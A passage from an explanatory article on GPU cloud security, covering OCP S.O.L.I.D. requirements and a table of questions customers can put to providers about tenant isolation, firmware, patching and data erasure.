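The requirements also include a software bill of materials, which lists the components in each release. An operator could use it to check whether the GSP firmware contains a third-party library with a newly discovered flaw. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, a reviewer can record that a device is secure even though it doesn't meet a requirement. The article promotes a review service that Keysight sells, but its advice to apply the requirements during design is sensible, because a vendor can't add a missing security processor to a finished chip.

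S.O.L.I.D. does not require a driver to check what its own device writes, so cloud operators that include it in purchase contracts should add that requirement.

### Questions for a provider

A customer can verify some of a provider's answers with an ordinary account. To verify the rest, the customer needs an auditor's report or a contract that allows an inspection.

| Question | Can a customer verify the answer? |
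|---|---|
| Does another customer's code call the same copy of nvidia.ko or the same vGPU manager? | Only in part. A customer who can load a kernel module either has a separate kernel or has found a serious mistake in the container's settings |
| Which driver version do you run? | Usually, from inside the container or virtual machine |
| How soon do you install security fixes? | Yes, over time, by recording the driver version after each bulletin |
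| Is ECC on? | Usually, because the GPU reports it |
| Is the host's IOMMU on and enforcing its limits? | Not reliably |
| Has anyone altered the GPU's firmware? | On an H100 or B200 in confidential computing mode, from a signed report; otherwise no |
| What do you erase between customers? | Only a failure. Finding someone else's data proves that the clean-up failed, but finding none doesn't prove that it worked |
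| Can tenants reach your management tools or network cards? | In part, by trying to connect, with permission |
| Who has reviewed the GPU's firmware, and which version? | Yes, if the vendor published the report |
| Where do you keep security logs, and when would you tell us about a breach? | No, so the contract should specify both |

A customer that a breach would seriously harm can ask to rent a second account and test whether either account can see or affect the other. The SemiAnalysis testers did this at one provider and ran code in their second account from the first. The test needs the provider's written permission, and a provider that refuses should at least be able to show the results of a similar test by someone else.
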